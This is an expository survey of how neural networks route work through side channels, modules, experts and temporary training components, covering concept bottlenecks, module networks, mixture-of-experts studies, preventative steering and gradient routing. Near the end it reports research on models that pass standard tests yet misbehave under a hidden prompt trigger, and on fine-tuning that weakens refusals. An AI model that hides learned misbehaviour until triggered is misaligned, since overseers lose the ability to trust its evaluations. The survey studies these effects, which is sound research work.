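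Still, the score measures something that the older concept completeness score does not. Completeness compares the information about the answer in the concepts with the information available to the whole model. Debot and Marra describe a model whose final layer gives every concept a weight of zero and reads the answer from one side-channel neuron. If the concepts contain enough information to determine the answer, this model gets a perfect completeness score even though it ignores the concepts. Like a successful probe, a high completeness score doesn't show that the model uses the information.

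#### Heavy use of the side channel when the concepts were sufficient

Debot and Marra trained five designs on two datasets. CelebA contains 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled with attributes such as blond hair or a beard. The models had to predict three of the labels (male, young and attractive) from the remaining attributes, which do not fully determine any of the three. In MNIST-Addition, each input is a pair of handwritten digits, the concepts are the two digits, and the answer is their sum, so the concepts fully determine the answer.

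They rounded every concept to yes or no and blocked the answer's gradient from reaching the concept units. This left little opportunity for information to leak through the concepts, so any extra information had to go through the side channel.

Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel on both datasets. This is unsurprising on CelebA, where the concepts leave out information relevant to the task. But it also happened on MNIST-Addition in the designs whose final step was a neural network, even though the concepts contained everything these models needed and the network could have learned to add the two digits.

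Debot and Marra did not test an explanation for this, but the theory of competing routes suggests one. Early in training, the concept units predict the digits poorly. The side channel learns from the same images, and because of the blocked gradient, it is the only path from the image that the loss on the answer can train. Once the side channel helps produce correct sums, little error remains to train the final step to add the concepts. Adding a side channel to a supervised step is therefore different from adding one to a calculator that returns exact results from the start of training.

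The comparison is less certain for models trained only for accuracy, because Debot and Marra cut off the channel in these models by setting it to its average value. That average may never have occurred in training, so, as with zero ablation, using it could make the models' dependence on the channel look greater than it is.

#### Missing information and missing computation

A side channel can also be useful when it contains no new information. Debot and Marra illustrate this with two concepts, c₁ and c₂, and an answer that is yes when exactly one of them is present (the XOR rule). Suppose the final step is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. With only the two concepts as inputs, it can get at most three of the four cases right. Two side-channel neurons solve the problem:

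| c₁ | c₂ | Neuron 1: c₁ without c₂ | Neuron 2: c₂ without c₁ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The final step now only has to add the two neurons. The two concepts determine the values of both neurons, so the side channel supplies only a computation that the final step cannot perform. A more capable final step would remove the need for the side channel, but labelling more concepts of the same simple kind would not.

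The experiments on MNIST-Addition support this. Designs with a simple final step were either accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. One of them, the Concept Memory Reasoner, stores a set of learned logical rules and should have been able to combine them into the right computation, but it failed to learn suitable rules. Debot and Marra then extracted rules from decision trees trained on the true concepts and answers, and put those rules into the model. With this correct routine installed, the model became almost perfectly accurate and almost independent of the side channel.

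#### A penalty for relying on the side channel

The same comparison can also guide training. Debot and Marra compute each prediction twice, with the side channel connected and with it cut off, and penalise the difference. The total loss becomes

L = L_answer + αL_concepts + βD(p, p̄)

where p and p̄ are the two predicted distributions, D measures how far apart they are, and α and β are weights. During this training, the value that replaces the side channel is itself learned, so the final step also becomes used to it. The penalised models therefore have an advantage in the score beyond any reduction in what they take from the side channel.

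The penalty greatly raised the score, and a larger β generally increased independence but lowered accuracy. On MNIST-Addition, the designs with a neural network as their final step could reach high accuracy while hardly using the side channel, so the bypass was unnecessary, as the dataset's construction implied.

The clearest example on CelebA is a model with a linear final step. The most accurate version trained with the penalty scored 84.75%, compared with 84.94% for the most accurate version without it. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy further. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unlabelled neurons. The penalty moved weight to concepts such as grey hair. It also made models respond better when someone corrected their concepts.

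A simpler method is side-channel dropout, which sets the whole channel to zero for randomly chosen batches during training. On CelebA, it raised independence only as far as it could without reducing accuracy. This makes sense because dropout trains the model to answer as well as possible both with and without the side channel. If the channel contains useful extra information, the best answers in the two cases will differ. Nothing in the dropout loss discourages that difference, but the penalty does, whether the information is a shortcut, a copy of the concepts, or something the concepts lack.

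### Steerling-8B: a concept layer in a language model

The largest of these image models had 892 concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). An automated pipeline first labelled the training text with concepts from a library of more than 33,000, ranging from broad topics such as sports to details such as ranked-choice ballot counting.

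A concept module sits between the transformer and the final layer that scores each possible token. It splits the transformer's last vector, h, into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

- The *known* part, k̂, is a sum of vectors for the labelled concepts, each weighted by how strongly the model detects that concept.
- The *unknown* part, û, is a similar sum over a much larger set of learned concepts that have no labels.
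- The *residual*, ε, is whatever remains, h − k̂ − û.

Because the final layer is linear, the score for a token y splits exactly into three contributions:

ℓ_y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

where W_y is the final layer's weight vector for that token. If a token's score is 10 and the three contributions are 6, 3 and 1, the labelled concepts supply 60% of it. Contributions can also be negative, so a summary of many predictions needs a rule for handling those that cancel out.

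Madsen and colleagues define *coverage* as the fraction of a prediction that comes from concepts rather than the residual. They trained models across a thousandfold range of computing power, using both ordinary next-token prediction and Steerling's method, which fills in masked tokens. Coverage increased with the size of the training run. Larger models also detected the labelled concepts more accurately and separated the known part from the unknown part more cleanly.

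These trends are encouraging, but the structure alone does not force the model to use its concepts. Substituting the definition of the residual gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

so with the residual in place, the final layer receives exactly the vector it would have received without the module. Only training encourages the model to use the concepts. Madsen and colleagues apply dropout to the residual, which makes the model practise predicting with less help from it, and train the concept scores to match the labels. They also train the unknown part to reconstruct what the known concepts leave out. The unknown part is therefore a side channel as well, and a fall in the residual's share could mean that more of the prediction goes through unlabelled concepts. To measure reliance on the labels, the known part has to be counted separately.

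The exact split also describes only the last addition. The model calculates its concept scores from h, after all the transformer layers have run, so those layers may already have determined the next token. Because the scores are continuous, they can also carry information beyond the named concepts, a problem called leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Its calculated contribution would be correct, but the label would describe only part of that contribution.

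They found that the concept module made training slightly less efficient, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is good evidence that adding labelled concepts need not reduce capability much. But the comparison uses the complete model, including its unknown part and residual, so it does not measure how capable the model would be with the labelled concepts alone.

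### When the concept set is incomplete

Most research on concept bottlenecks treats leakage and side channels as faults. Critics argue that these faults make corrections unpredictable, because overwriting a concept may also destroy hidden information or leave a signal elsewhere that contradicts the correction. They also argue that a user who sees only the concepts can no longer follow how the model reached its answer, and that the extra information may include shortcuts.

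In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga defended leakage on the grounds that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. A classifier that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will make mistakes however well it predicts its other concepts. To be accurate, it needs access to

I(Y; X | C)

which is the information about the answer that the image contains and the concepts lack. A strict bottleneck blocks this information by design.

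Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and each concept's own contribution stays in the part of the model that a correction overwrites. The first condition motivates an additional training loss, which penalises the model for wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their true values. Because the correct values are already there, the side channel can reduce this loss mainly by supplying the missing information rather than by recomputing the concepts.

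The main experiment used the bird dataset with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A strict, independently trained bottleneck was 47.6% accurate. A model with the same concepts plus 500 unlabelled units, trained with a strong version of the additional loss, was 73.3% accurate and predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting its concepts improved its answers further. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the strict bottleneck with all 22 concepts corrected, so the unlabelled units must have contributed information that the concepts did not contain. Without the additional loss, corrections had little effect on models with this many unlabelled units.

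Espinosa Zarlenga got an even more surprising result from a network with no concept loss. While the network was being trained to give the right answers, 22 ordinary units near its output were set to the true concept values. The trained network responded to corrections of those units. The units had also begun to represent the concepts, with higher values for a bird that had the concept than for one that didn't about 81% of the time. Supplying correct values during training had taught the later layer to use them and the earlier layers to produce them.

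These results show that a side channel does not always prevent a model from using its concepts. They are weaker evidence that the model relies mainly on them. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the strict and leaky models and found that an average of 4.3 were the same, nearly as many as between two strict models trained from different random starts. But 500 smaller weights can together contribute more than the top five. As Debot and Marra point out, a model can respond well to corrections while getting much of its answer from the side channel.

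The disagreement is partly about two different requirements. Correcting a concept tests whether the model uses it, while cutting off the side channel tests whether the model needs anything else. When concepts are missing, an accurate model should respond to corrections but also rely on the side channel, and a penalty that prevents this reliance will discard useful information. Shortcuts remain a risk because the unlabelled units could encode the background of a bird image as easily as the shape of the bird's beak. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern but regards it as a general problem with neural networks.

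Incomplete concepts cannot explain the results on MNIST-Addition, though, because the two digits fully determine their sum. The networks still relied on the side channel until Debot and Marra penalised it. A network may therefore use a side channel for more than the concepts leave out. If designers can identify inputs for which the concepts do determine the answer, they can test for this by cutting off the channel on those inputs alone. If the predictions change, the network was using the channel for work that a capable final step could have done from the concepts.

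## Experiments that fix the division into modules

The labels in a concept bottleneck specify what the supervised layer should contain. Designers often lack such labels, but they may know which steps a problem needs and in what order. They can then build one small network, or module, for each step, connect the modules in that order, and train the whole system on the final answers alone. This design does not guarantee that each module learns its own step.

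### Neural module networks

Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks in 2016. A parser turns each question into a program, which determines which modules run and where their outputs go. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, give the example "All the dogs are black", which the network has to judge true or false of a pair of photographs. The program is

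equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

Suppose the photographs show one black dog and one white dog. The modules should then work as follows:

1. An object detector draws boxes around things in the photographs, and *find* gives each box a probability of containing a dog. Both dogs should score highly.
2. *Filter* takes these probabilities and keeps only the black dog.
3. *Count* returns 2 for the output of *find* and 1 for the output of *filter*.
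4. *Equal* compares the two numbers and returns False.

Subramanian and colleagues gave the network the correct program for every sentence. On an example like this one, their basic network correctly answered False, but *find* had missed one of the dogs. They concluded that *find* had merged with *filter* and was searching for black dogs directly. If the later modules had only counted what they received, both counts would have been 1 and the answer True, so those modules were probably using information that *find* had not passed on.

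To check the modules systematically, experts marked the correct boxes for each step of 536 examples. Subramanian and colleagues compared these with the boxes that each trained module gave a probability above 0.5. Their *module-wise faithfulness* score is 1 if a module selects all the correct boxes and no others. The best achievable average was 0.89, because the detector sometimes drew no suitable box.

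| Version of the network | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| *Count* can see the image | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| *Count* only adds up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| *Count* also corrects for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, with words stripped of their context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Same, with *find* and *filter* pretrained on labelled objects | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

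The basic version was nearly as accurate as a network without modules, which scored 71.7%, but its modules hardly did their assigned work. Its *count* module received the image features along with the probabilities, so it could learn to find and filter objects by itself. In one case *find* gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but *count* had taken over its job and still returned the right number, three.

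The simplest *count* module has no weights and receives no image, so its answer can be right only if earlier modules give it suitable probabilities. Using it more than doubled faithfulness and lowered accuracy by about three points.

The model could also get around the plan through the word vectors. In a transformer, the vector for "car" in the phrase "red car" can also encode that the car is red. *Find* can then look for red cars, which makes *filter* unnecessary. Blanking out the other words before computing the vector prevents this.

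Even with both changes, faithfulness reached only about half its maximum. Part of the shortfall is unrelated to modules performing each other's functions, since *find* scored 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins, which are rare in the data.

Subramanian and colleagues ran a similar test on questions about written passages. They measured faithfulness as an error, so lower is better. Rough automatic labels for the modules that pick out numbers and dates cut this error from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answers also improved slightly. The *find* and *filter* modules improved too, although they had no labels of their own. In a version without example programs, removing a module that could read the answer straight from the passage lowered the error from 9.5 to 6.9, but also lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

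Faithful modules did not reliably generalise better. On images, the least faithful network tended to do best on new kinds of program. On text, a network trained on questions about maximums and tested on minimums improved from 32.3 to 78.3 when its modules had labels. Subramanian and colleagues measured only each module's output, without ablating any module or swapping its output. These measurements can show that a module isn't doing its job in the prescribed form, but not whether later modules use a correct output.

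### When every later step is exact

Designers can go further and write all the later steps as ordinary code, so that only the module that reads the input has to learn. This design, called neuro-symbolic, prevents the later steps from learning to do the reading, but it doesn't guarantee that the module reads the input correctly.

A network that reads two handwritten digits and passes its readings to an exact adder can get every training sum right while misreading every digit. If the training examples are all either 1 + 4 or 2 + 3, it can read 1 as 2, 2 as 1, 3 as 4 and 4 as 3, and every sum is still 5. Given 1 + 3, it then answers 6 instead of 4. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls such misreadings reasoning shortcuts and says that many tasks do not contain enough information to rule them out. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026)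 traces them to symmetries in the supplied rules, like the swap of digits here.

Some programs tolerate even more errors because they ignore part of their input. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a model that misjudged an object's size and still answered correctly because the program disregarded that object. In all these cases the error is in the program's input, and the network still depends completely on the supplied program, as a swap test on the program's output would confirm.

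### Learned routing and true routing

Modules can also work side by side, with a router that decides how much each one contributes to the output. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on artificial tasks for which they knew the ideal division of labour. In the simplest, each example consists of two numbers and a rule label c, and the correct output is

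y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

One rule might be 2x₁ − x₂ and another x₁ + 3x₂. The tasks had between 2 and 32 rules, and every modular network had exactly as many modules as there were rules. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | What sets each module's contribution |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since it is one large network |
| Modular | A learned function of the numbers and the rule label |
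| Modular-op | A learned function of the rule label only |
| GT-Modular | The true rule, so each rule has its own module |

They measured collapse and specialisation separately. One collapse score looks at the least used module. With R modules, and p(m) as module m's average share of the work, it is

1 − R · min p(m)

which is 0 when all modules do equal work and 1 when one of them does nothing. One specialisation score is

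1 − I(module; rule) / log R

where I is mutual information. It is 0 if each rule has its own module and 1 if the choice of module is unrelated to the rule.

Suppose there are four rules and four modules. Two rules have their own modules, the other two share a module, and the fourth module is idle. The collapse score is 1. Knowing the module gives 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule, so the specialisation score is 0.25. A router that chose modules at random would get a perfect 0 for collapse but the worst possible specialisation score, 1. Equal use of the modules therefore doesn't show that they specialise in different rules.

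Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models. Networks with true routing did best in most comparisons and learned faster. Learned routing usually beat the monolithic network, but often only by a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic network was sometimes better. As the number of rules grew, the gap between learned and true routing widened, collapse became more severe, and the modules specialised less. Showing the router only the rule label helped just a little, even though the router then only had to learn to match labels to modules.

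The gap exists because gradient descent didn't find the better solution. A lack of capacity can't explain it, because Mittal and colleagues proved that a network with learned routing can represent anything the true-routing network can. A lack of data can't explain it either, since every training step used new examples. Tuning might narrow the gap, as Mittal and colleagues used the same generic settings throughout.

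True routing worked well here, but the correct programs that Subramanian and colleagues supplied did not make their modules faithful. The difference is probably in how the modules connect. With true routing, each module is trained only on examples of its own rule. In a chain, all the modules work on the same example, and the final answer does not determine how the work should be divided among them.

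Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that a network can be fairly modular in its wiring and still have almost no division of function between its modules. The modules reliably specialized only when the connections between them were very sparse.

### Module collapse and its remedies

*Module collapse* is the extreme case, in which a router sends nearly everything to one or two modules. Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019) explain in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* that collapse reinforces itself. A module that starts out slightly better gets more of the examples, improves from the extra training, and attracts still more examples, while the others stay close to their random starting weights.

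They illustrate this with data scattered around two different straight lines. The ideal solution gives each line its own module. But if one module starts closer to the data than the rest, the router uses it for everything, and that module learns a compromise that fits neither line well. The router's choice is correct at each moment, because this module is the best one available. Similarly, a route that already works deprives its competitor of gradient.

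Early remedies included rewarding the router for varied choices, training the router and the modules in alternation, and letting the router see only a task label. Large language models mostly use a *load-balancing loss* instead. For N modules it is

N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to module i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four modules, the loss is 1 if the router treats them all equally and 4 if it sends everything to one.

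This remedy can itself prevent specialisation. Training software usually computes the balancing loss separately on each small group of texts that one processor handles. If a group is all computer code, the loss pushes the router to spread code evenly over every module. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed the loss over the whole training batch instead, so the router could favour some modules for code as long as other texts used the rest. The modules developed clear preferences for particular subjects only with the larger batch. The models also scored higher, for example 43.5% instead of 41.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Balancing over only as many tokens as a small group contains, but drawn at random from the whole batch, worked almost as well, so the variety of the texts mattered more than their number. Other developers have since adopted the method,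 for example in *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025).

### Do experts in language models specialise?

The models in these experiments are *mixtures of experts*. Each layer has many smaller MLPs, called experts, instead of a single MLP, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Developers use this design mainly because it saves computation, but many have also expected experts to divide the work by subject, such as mathematics or law. Nobody assigns an expert its subject, so researchers have no exact job to check it against.

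Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found little division by subject in three models. In the layers they describe, between two and five experts received 30% to 70% of the routing weight across all subjects. This happened even in a model whose designers had added two experts that always run, to handle common knowledge so that the others could specialise. Masking the dominant experts in a single layer cut the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. But they did not mask other experts for comparison, so part of the drop might have occurred whichever experts were masked. They also recorded routing mainly at the last token of each question. In multiple-choice tests that token may be much the same whatever the subject, which would exaggerate the overlap in routing between subjects.

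Other studies find specialisation that doesn't follow subjects. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe experts with narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but *RouterInterp* (2026) concludes that each expert covers a collection of unrelated narrow topics. Both may be right, because Herbst and colleagues labelled experts from the texts on which they were most active, which could hide topics on which they were less active. According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), routers group tokens whose internal vectors are similar, and whether those tokens also share a subject depends on the layer. Specialisation also varies between models. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), 56% of the experts in a Qwen model preferred either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

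Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile some of these results by looking at single neurons. For each subject or language, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while different kinds shared only 15% to 24%. The specialised neurons were spread over experts that also served other subjects, so the models do divide up some of the work, but not along the boundaries between experts.

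Removing experts tests this more directly. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) kept only the experts that a model used most for a given subject. If those experts contained the model's ability in that subject, the model should have kept that ability without the others.

| Experts kept | Accuracy lost, standard model | Accuracy lost, EMO |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 10 points | About 1 point |
| 12.5% | 10–15 points | About 3 points |

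The standard model lost about 15 points with an eighth of its experts, which was at the top of that range. EMO has the same architecture and differs only in training, which routes all the tokens in a document to experts from a shared pool but allows different documents to use different pools. Since a document usually keeps to one subject, experts that serve the same subject learn to work together. With all its experts, EMO was about as good as the standard model overall, though slightly worse at mathematics problems. Both models had the same division into experts, so the separation came from the restriction on routing during training.

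### Competition between modules

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) trained small image classifiers without a learned router. They split a layer into blocks of neurons and let only the most active block pass on its output. One added loss term rewards a clear winner for each image, and another prevents collapse by rewarding equal use of the blocks over many images. Neither term uses the images' classes.

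With four blocks and 100 classes, the network whose blocks competed reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. Knowing which block won gave 0.65 nats of information about the class, out of a possible 1.39, while knowing which block was most active in the ordinary network gave 0.04. A learned router was about as accurate as competition with four blocks, but with 16 its accuracy fell to 51.0%, while competition reached 56.8%.

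In a control version, every block stayed active during training. The most active block still varied with the class, but accuracy fell when that block was used alone, because the blocks had learned to depend on one another. A block being most active for certain classes therefore doesn't show that it can classify them accurately by itself.

Rossigneux and Haroun also assigned each class to the block that won most often for it, then ablated the blocks one at a time:

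| Layer and network | Accuracy lost on the block's own classes | Accuracy lost on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, competition | 22.4 points | 11.4 points |
| Middle layer, ordinary network | 32.2 points | 21.6 points |
| Last hidden layer, competition | 27.3 points | 9.2 points |
| Last hidden layer, ordinary network | 19.9 points | 13.1 points |

In the last hidden layer, competition made the damage from removing a block much more selective. In the middle layer, it had little effect on selectivity, although the blocks there carried far more information about the class than those of an ordinary network. Removing a middle-layer block hurt its own classes 11.0 points more than the others with competition and 10.6 points more without it.

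## Experiments that supply a component in training and then remove it

Rossigneux and Haroun removed blocks from a trained network to find out what each one contributed. In other methods, researchers add a component specifically so that they can remove it after training. During training, the component supplies something unwanted, such as a guess based on a misleading cue. This works only if the network doesn't also learn to supply the same thing through its own weights.

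A model with one trainable number shows the reasoning. Suppose fitting the training data requires an unwanted shift of size s in the network's output. The component supplies c of that shift, and the trainable weights supply w. The loss is

L = ½(s − c − w)²

and training ends at w = s − c, which is also what remains after someone removes the component. If the component supplies half of the shift, the weights learn the other half. If it supplies all of it, the weights get no gradient, like the bypass in the two-weight model when the routine was already connected. If it supplies 1.5s, the weights learn −0.5s, a tendency in the opposite direction. The model assumes that the network can't turn the component down. If it can, it may learn the whole shift itself.

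### A companion model trained only on the bias

An early version of this method dealt with shortcuts that researchers already knew about. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) used datasets such as VQA-CP, which contains questions about photographs. In the training questions, the most common answer to "What sport..." is "tennis", so a model can often guess correctly without using the photograph. In the test questions, the most common answer is "skiing".

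They first trained a small companion model that received only the misleading cue, in this case the type of question. They then trained the main model together with the finished companion, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each answer:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p is the main model's probabilities, b is the companion's, and softmax rescales their products to add up to 1. The loss applies to the combined prediction p̂, but training changes only the main model, which makes predictions without the companion at test time.

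One of their artificial datasets shows why this can work. Each example is a pair of sentences with one of three labels, and an added token matches the correct label 80% of the time. The companion therefore predicts 0.8 for the label the token indicates and 0.1 for each of the others. If the main model assigns each label a probability of one third, the combined prediction is the same as the companion's, which is already the best possible prediction from the token alone. On average, the main model can't reduce the loss by learning what the token means, only by using the sentences.

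The argument assumes that the cue is independent of the rest of the input once the label is known. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption in another dataset by adding a marker that showed when the token was unreliable. On those examples, the main model learned to cancel out the companion's guess. Without the companion, it gave the label suggested by the token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with about 33% for an unbiased model. This matches the case in which the component supplies too much and the weights learn to counteract it.

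To prevent this, they let the main model decide how much to trust the companion on each input x:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The gate g(x) is a learned, non-negative number. It solved the problem with the marker by falling to zero when the token was unreliable and averaging 1.91 otherwise. But a gate near zero also removes the companion's influence, so the main model could learn the bias itself. Clark and colleagues therefore discouraged such gates by adding a penalty that keeps the companion's gated prediction far from uniform.

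| Test in which the cue misleads | Ordinary training | Product | With gate | With gate and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs with token and marker | 63.2% | 71.9% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Questions about photographs | 39.2% | 39.9% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Reading questions with a distracting sentence | 42.5 | 47.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| Trivia about places, after training on other topics | 41.2% | 44.4% | 41.2% | 47.8% |

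The reading scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. In the last two rows, the gate alone did not improve the scores, and its average value was only 0.13 for reading and 0.25 for trivia. Adding the penalty raised the averages above 5 and improved the scores. Removing the companion therefore helped only when the main model had relied on it during training.

The last column makes the method look somewhat better than it is because Clark and colleagues used the test sets to choose the strength of the penalty. The method also lowers performance on ordinary questions, where the cue is useful. The score on the standard reading test fell from 80.6 to 75.9. Clark and colleagues add that the main model may learn little from examples the companion already answers correctly, even when it could have learned something useful from them.

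### Preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied the same idea to a language model's activations in their 2025 work on persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making up facts). *Preventative steering* uses it as follows:

1. Average the model's activations over responses that show the trait and over responses that don't. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector v.
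2. During fine-tuning, replace the residual stream h with h + cv, where c sets the strength. This pushes the model towards the unwanted trait.
3. Train the weights as usual with the vector in place.
4. Stop adding the vector when fine-tuning ends.

Fine-tuning on data that contain the trait would normally shift the weights in the direction of v. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding v during training makes this shift unnecessary. Inference-time steering, the more obvious alternative, subtracts v whenever the model is in use.

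In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi compared the two methods on a task that can encourage hallucination. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. For the model, an unfamiliar true fact is much like an invented one, so learning many new facts may also make it more likely to hallucinate.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Both steering methods could bring hallucination back to its original score of about 20 out of 100. Subtracting the vector after training, with c = 2, lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37% and also lowered scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Adding it during training, with c = 1.25, left accuracy at 79% and MMLU scores unchanged, so the model learned most of the facts without becoming more prone to hallucinate.

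Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering with harmless medical answers and with text the model had generated itself. Neither dataset induces the traits, so in the one-number model s is zero and the weights should learn −c. Consistent with this, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, while MMLU scores hardly changed. The weights had probably learned to counteract the vector, so the model behaved differently after its removal than it would have without steering.

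### The audit of preventative steering

Good scores on the chosen trait and on general knowledge do not rule out other changes. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that induce sycophancy or hallucination. During training, they added the vector at one layer, at strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25, and they removed it before evaluating each model. They also measured attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

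| Trait | Model | Trait expression, c = 3 | Attack success, c = 0 → c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

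Without steering, trait expression was between 89% and 100%, so even at the greatest steering strength, most of the models had learned much of the trait in their own weights. At c = 1.25, where Chen and Arditi returned hallucination to its original level, hallucination was still above 96% in all three models. Chen and Arditi's method may have worked better because they added the vector at every layer, which supplies more of the shift. They also trained on new facts, which encourage hallucination only indirectly, whereas Tang and colleagues trained on examples of it.

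The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination, probably because fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened refusals. Without steering, attacks on Llama succeeded 61% of the time after that training, but 8% of the time after training on the sycophancy data. If the vector also contains something that weakens refusals, the weights would have learned less of that weakening when the vector was added during training. A direction that researchers label "hallucination" may therefore supply more than hallucination, just as a concept value can leak information beyond its label.

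This side effect mostly made the models safer, but not consistently. On XSTest, another set of unsafe requests, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of them after strong hallucination steering. Sycophancy steering raised the larger Qwen model's compliance on XSTest from 42% to 59% but did not change its attack success rate on HarmBench. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as steering strength changed, so they did not reveal these effects. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

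### Does the content of the component matter?

Any large disturbance during training might interfere with learning a trait, so Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested in *Inoculation Adapters* whether the component has to supply the trait itself. They used adapters instead of vectors, training one only on examples of the unwanted trait and then freezing it. With this adapter attached, they trained a second on data that contained both the unwanted trait and a wanted one, and kept only the second.

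They compared the frozen adapter with two controls across nine combinations of traits and models. An adapter with random weights of the same overall size did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait in some cases, but the matching adapter worked best. This is good evidence that most of the protection comes from what the component supplies. The size of the adapters' advantage over preventative steering is less certain because the confidence intervals are wide.

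The method can also separate two abilities that always occur together in the data. In one experiment, Riché and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in French and encoded with a cipher that shifted each letter according to its position in the word. The frozen adapter supplied the cipher. After they removed the adapter, the model answered in French but had not reliably learned the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word during this training.

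A trait can seem to disappear when the component is removed, even though the model has learned it and still shows it under certain conditions. This can happen with *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour and later prompts don't. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains the right trigger. Riché and colleagues found that even a prompt saying "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could bring the behaviour back.

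Riché and colleagues found no new triggers of this kind with their basic adapter. They also tried versions with learned gates that reduce the frozen adapter's effect on some inputs. The gated versions retained more of the wanted trait, but they also produced triggers, especially when a gate controlled the second adapter too. As in Clark and colleagues' experiments, giving the network control over the component made removal less reliable.

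### Gradient routing

The methods so far supply the unwanted behaviour before the main training begins. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) instead sets aside an empty region of the network and arranges for the behaviour to develop there. The forward pass runs as usual, but the backward pass multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example, where 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it. For examples of an unwanted ability, the mask blocks the gradient outside the chosen region, so these examples update only that region, which can be deleted after training.

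Their main test used a model with 28 million weights and a collection of children's stories, about a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They wanted to remove what the model learned from that fifth. They added neurons to the model, routed selected tokens from those stories to the new neurons, deleted the neurons, and then briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

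An alternative is to filter the unwanted stories out of the training data, which works well if someone has labelled all of them. When Cloud and colleagues left some unlabelled, gradient routing removed the ability more thoroughly than filtering did, but it also made the model somewhat worse at the stories it was meant to keep.

The proposed explanation for this advantage is *absorption*. Routing the labelled examples creates features in the chosen region that also help with similar, unlabelled examples. These features reduce the prediction error on the unlabelled examples, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same thing.

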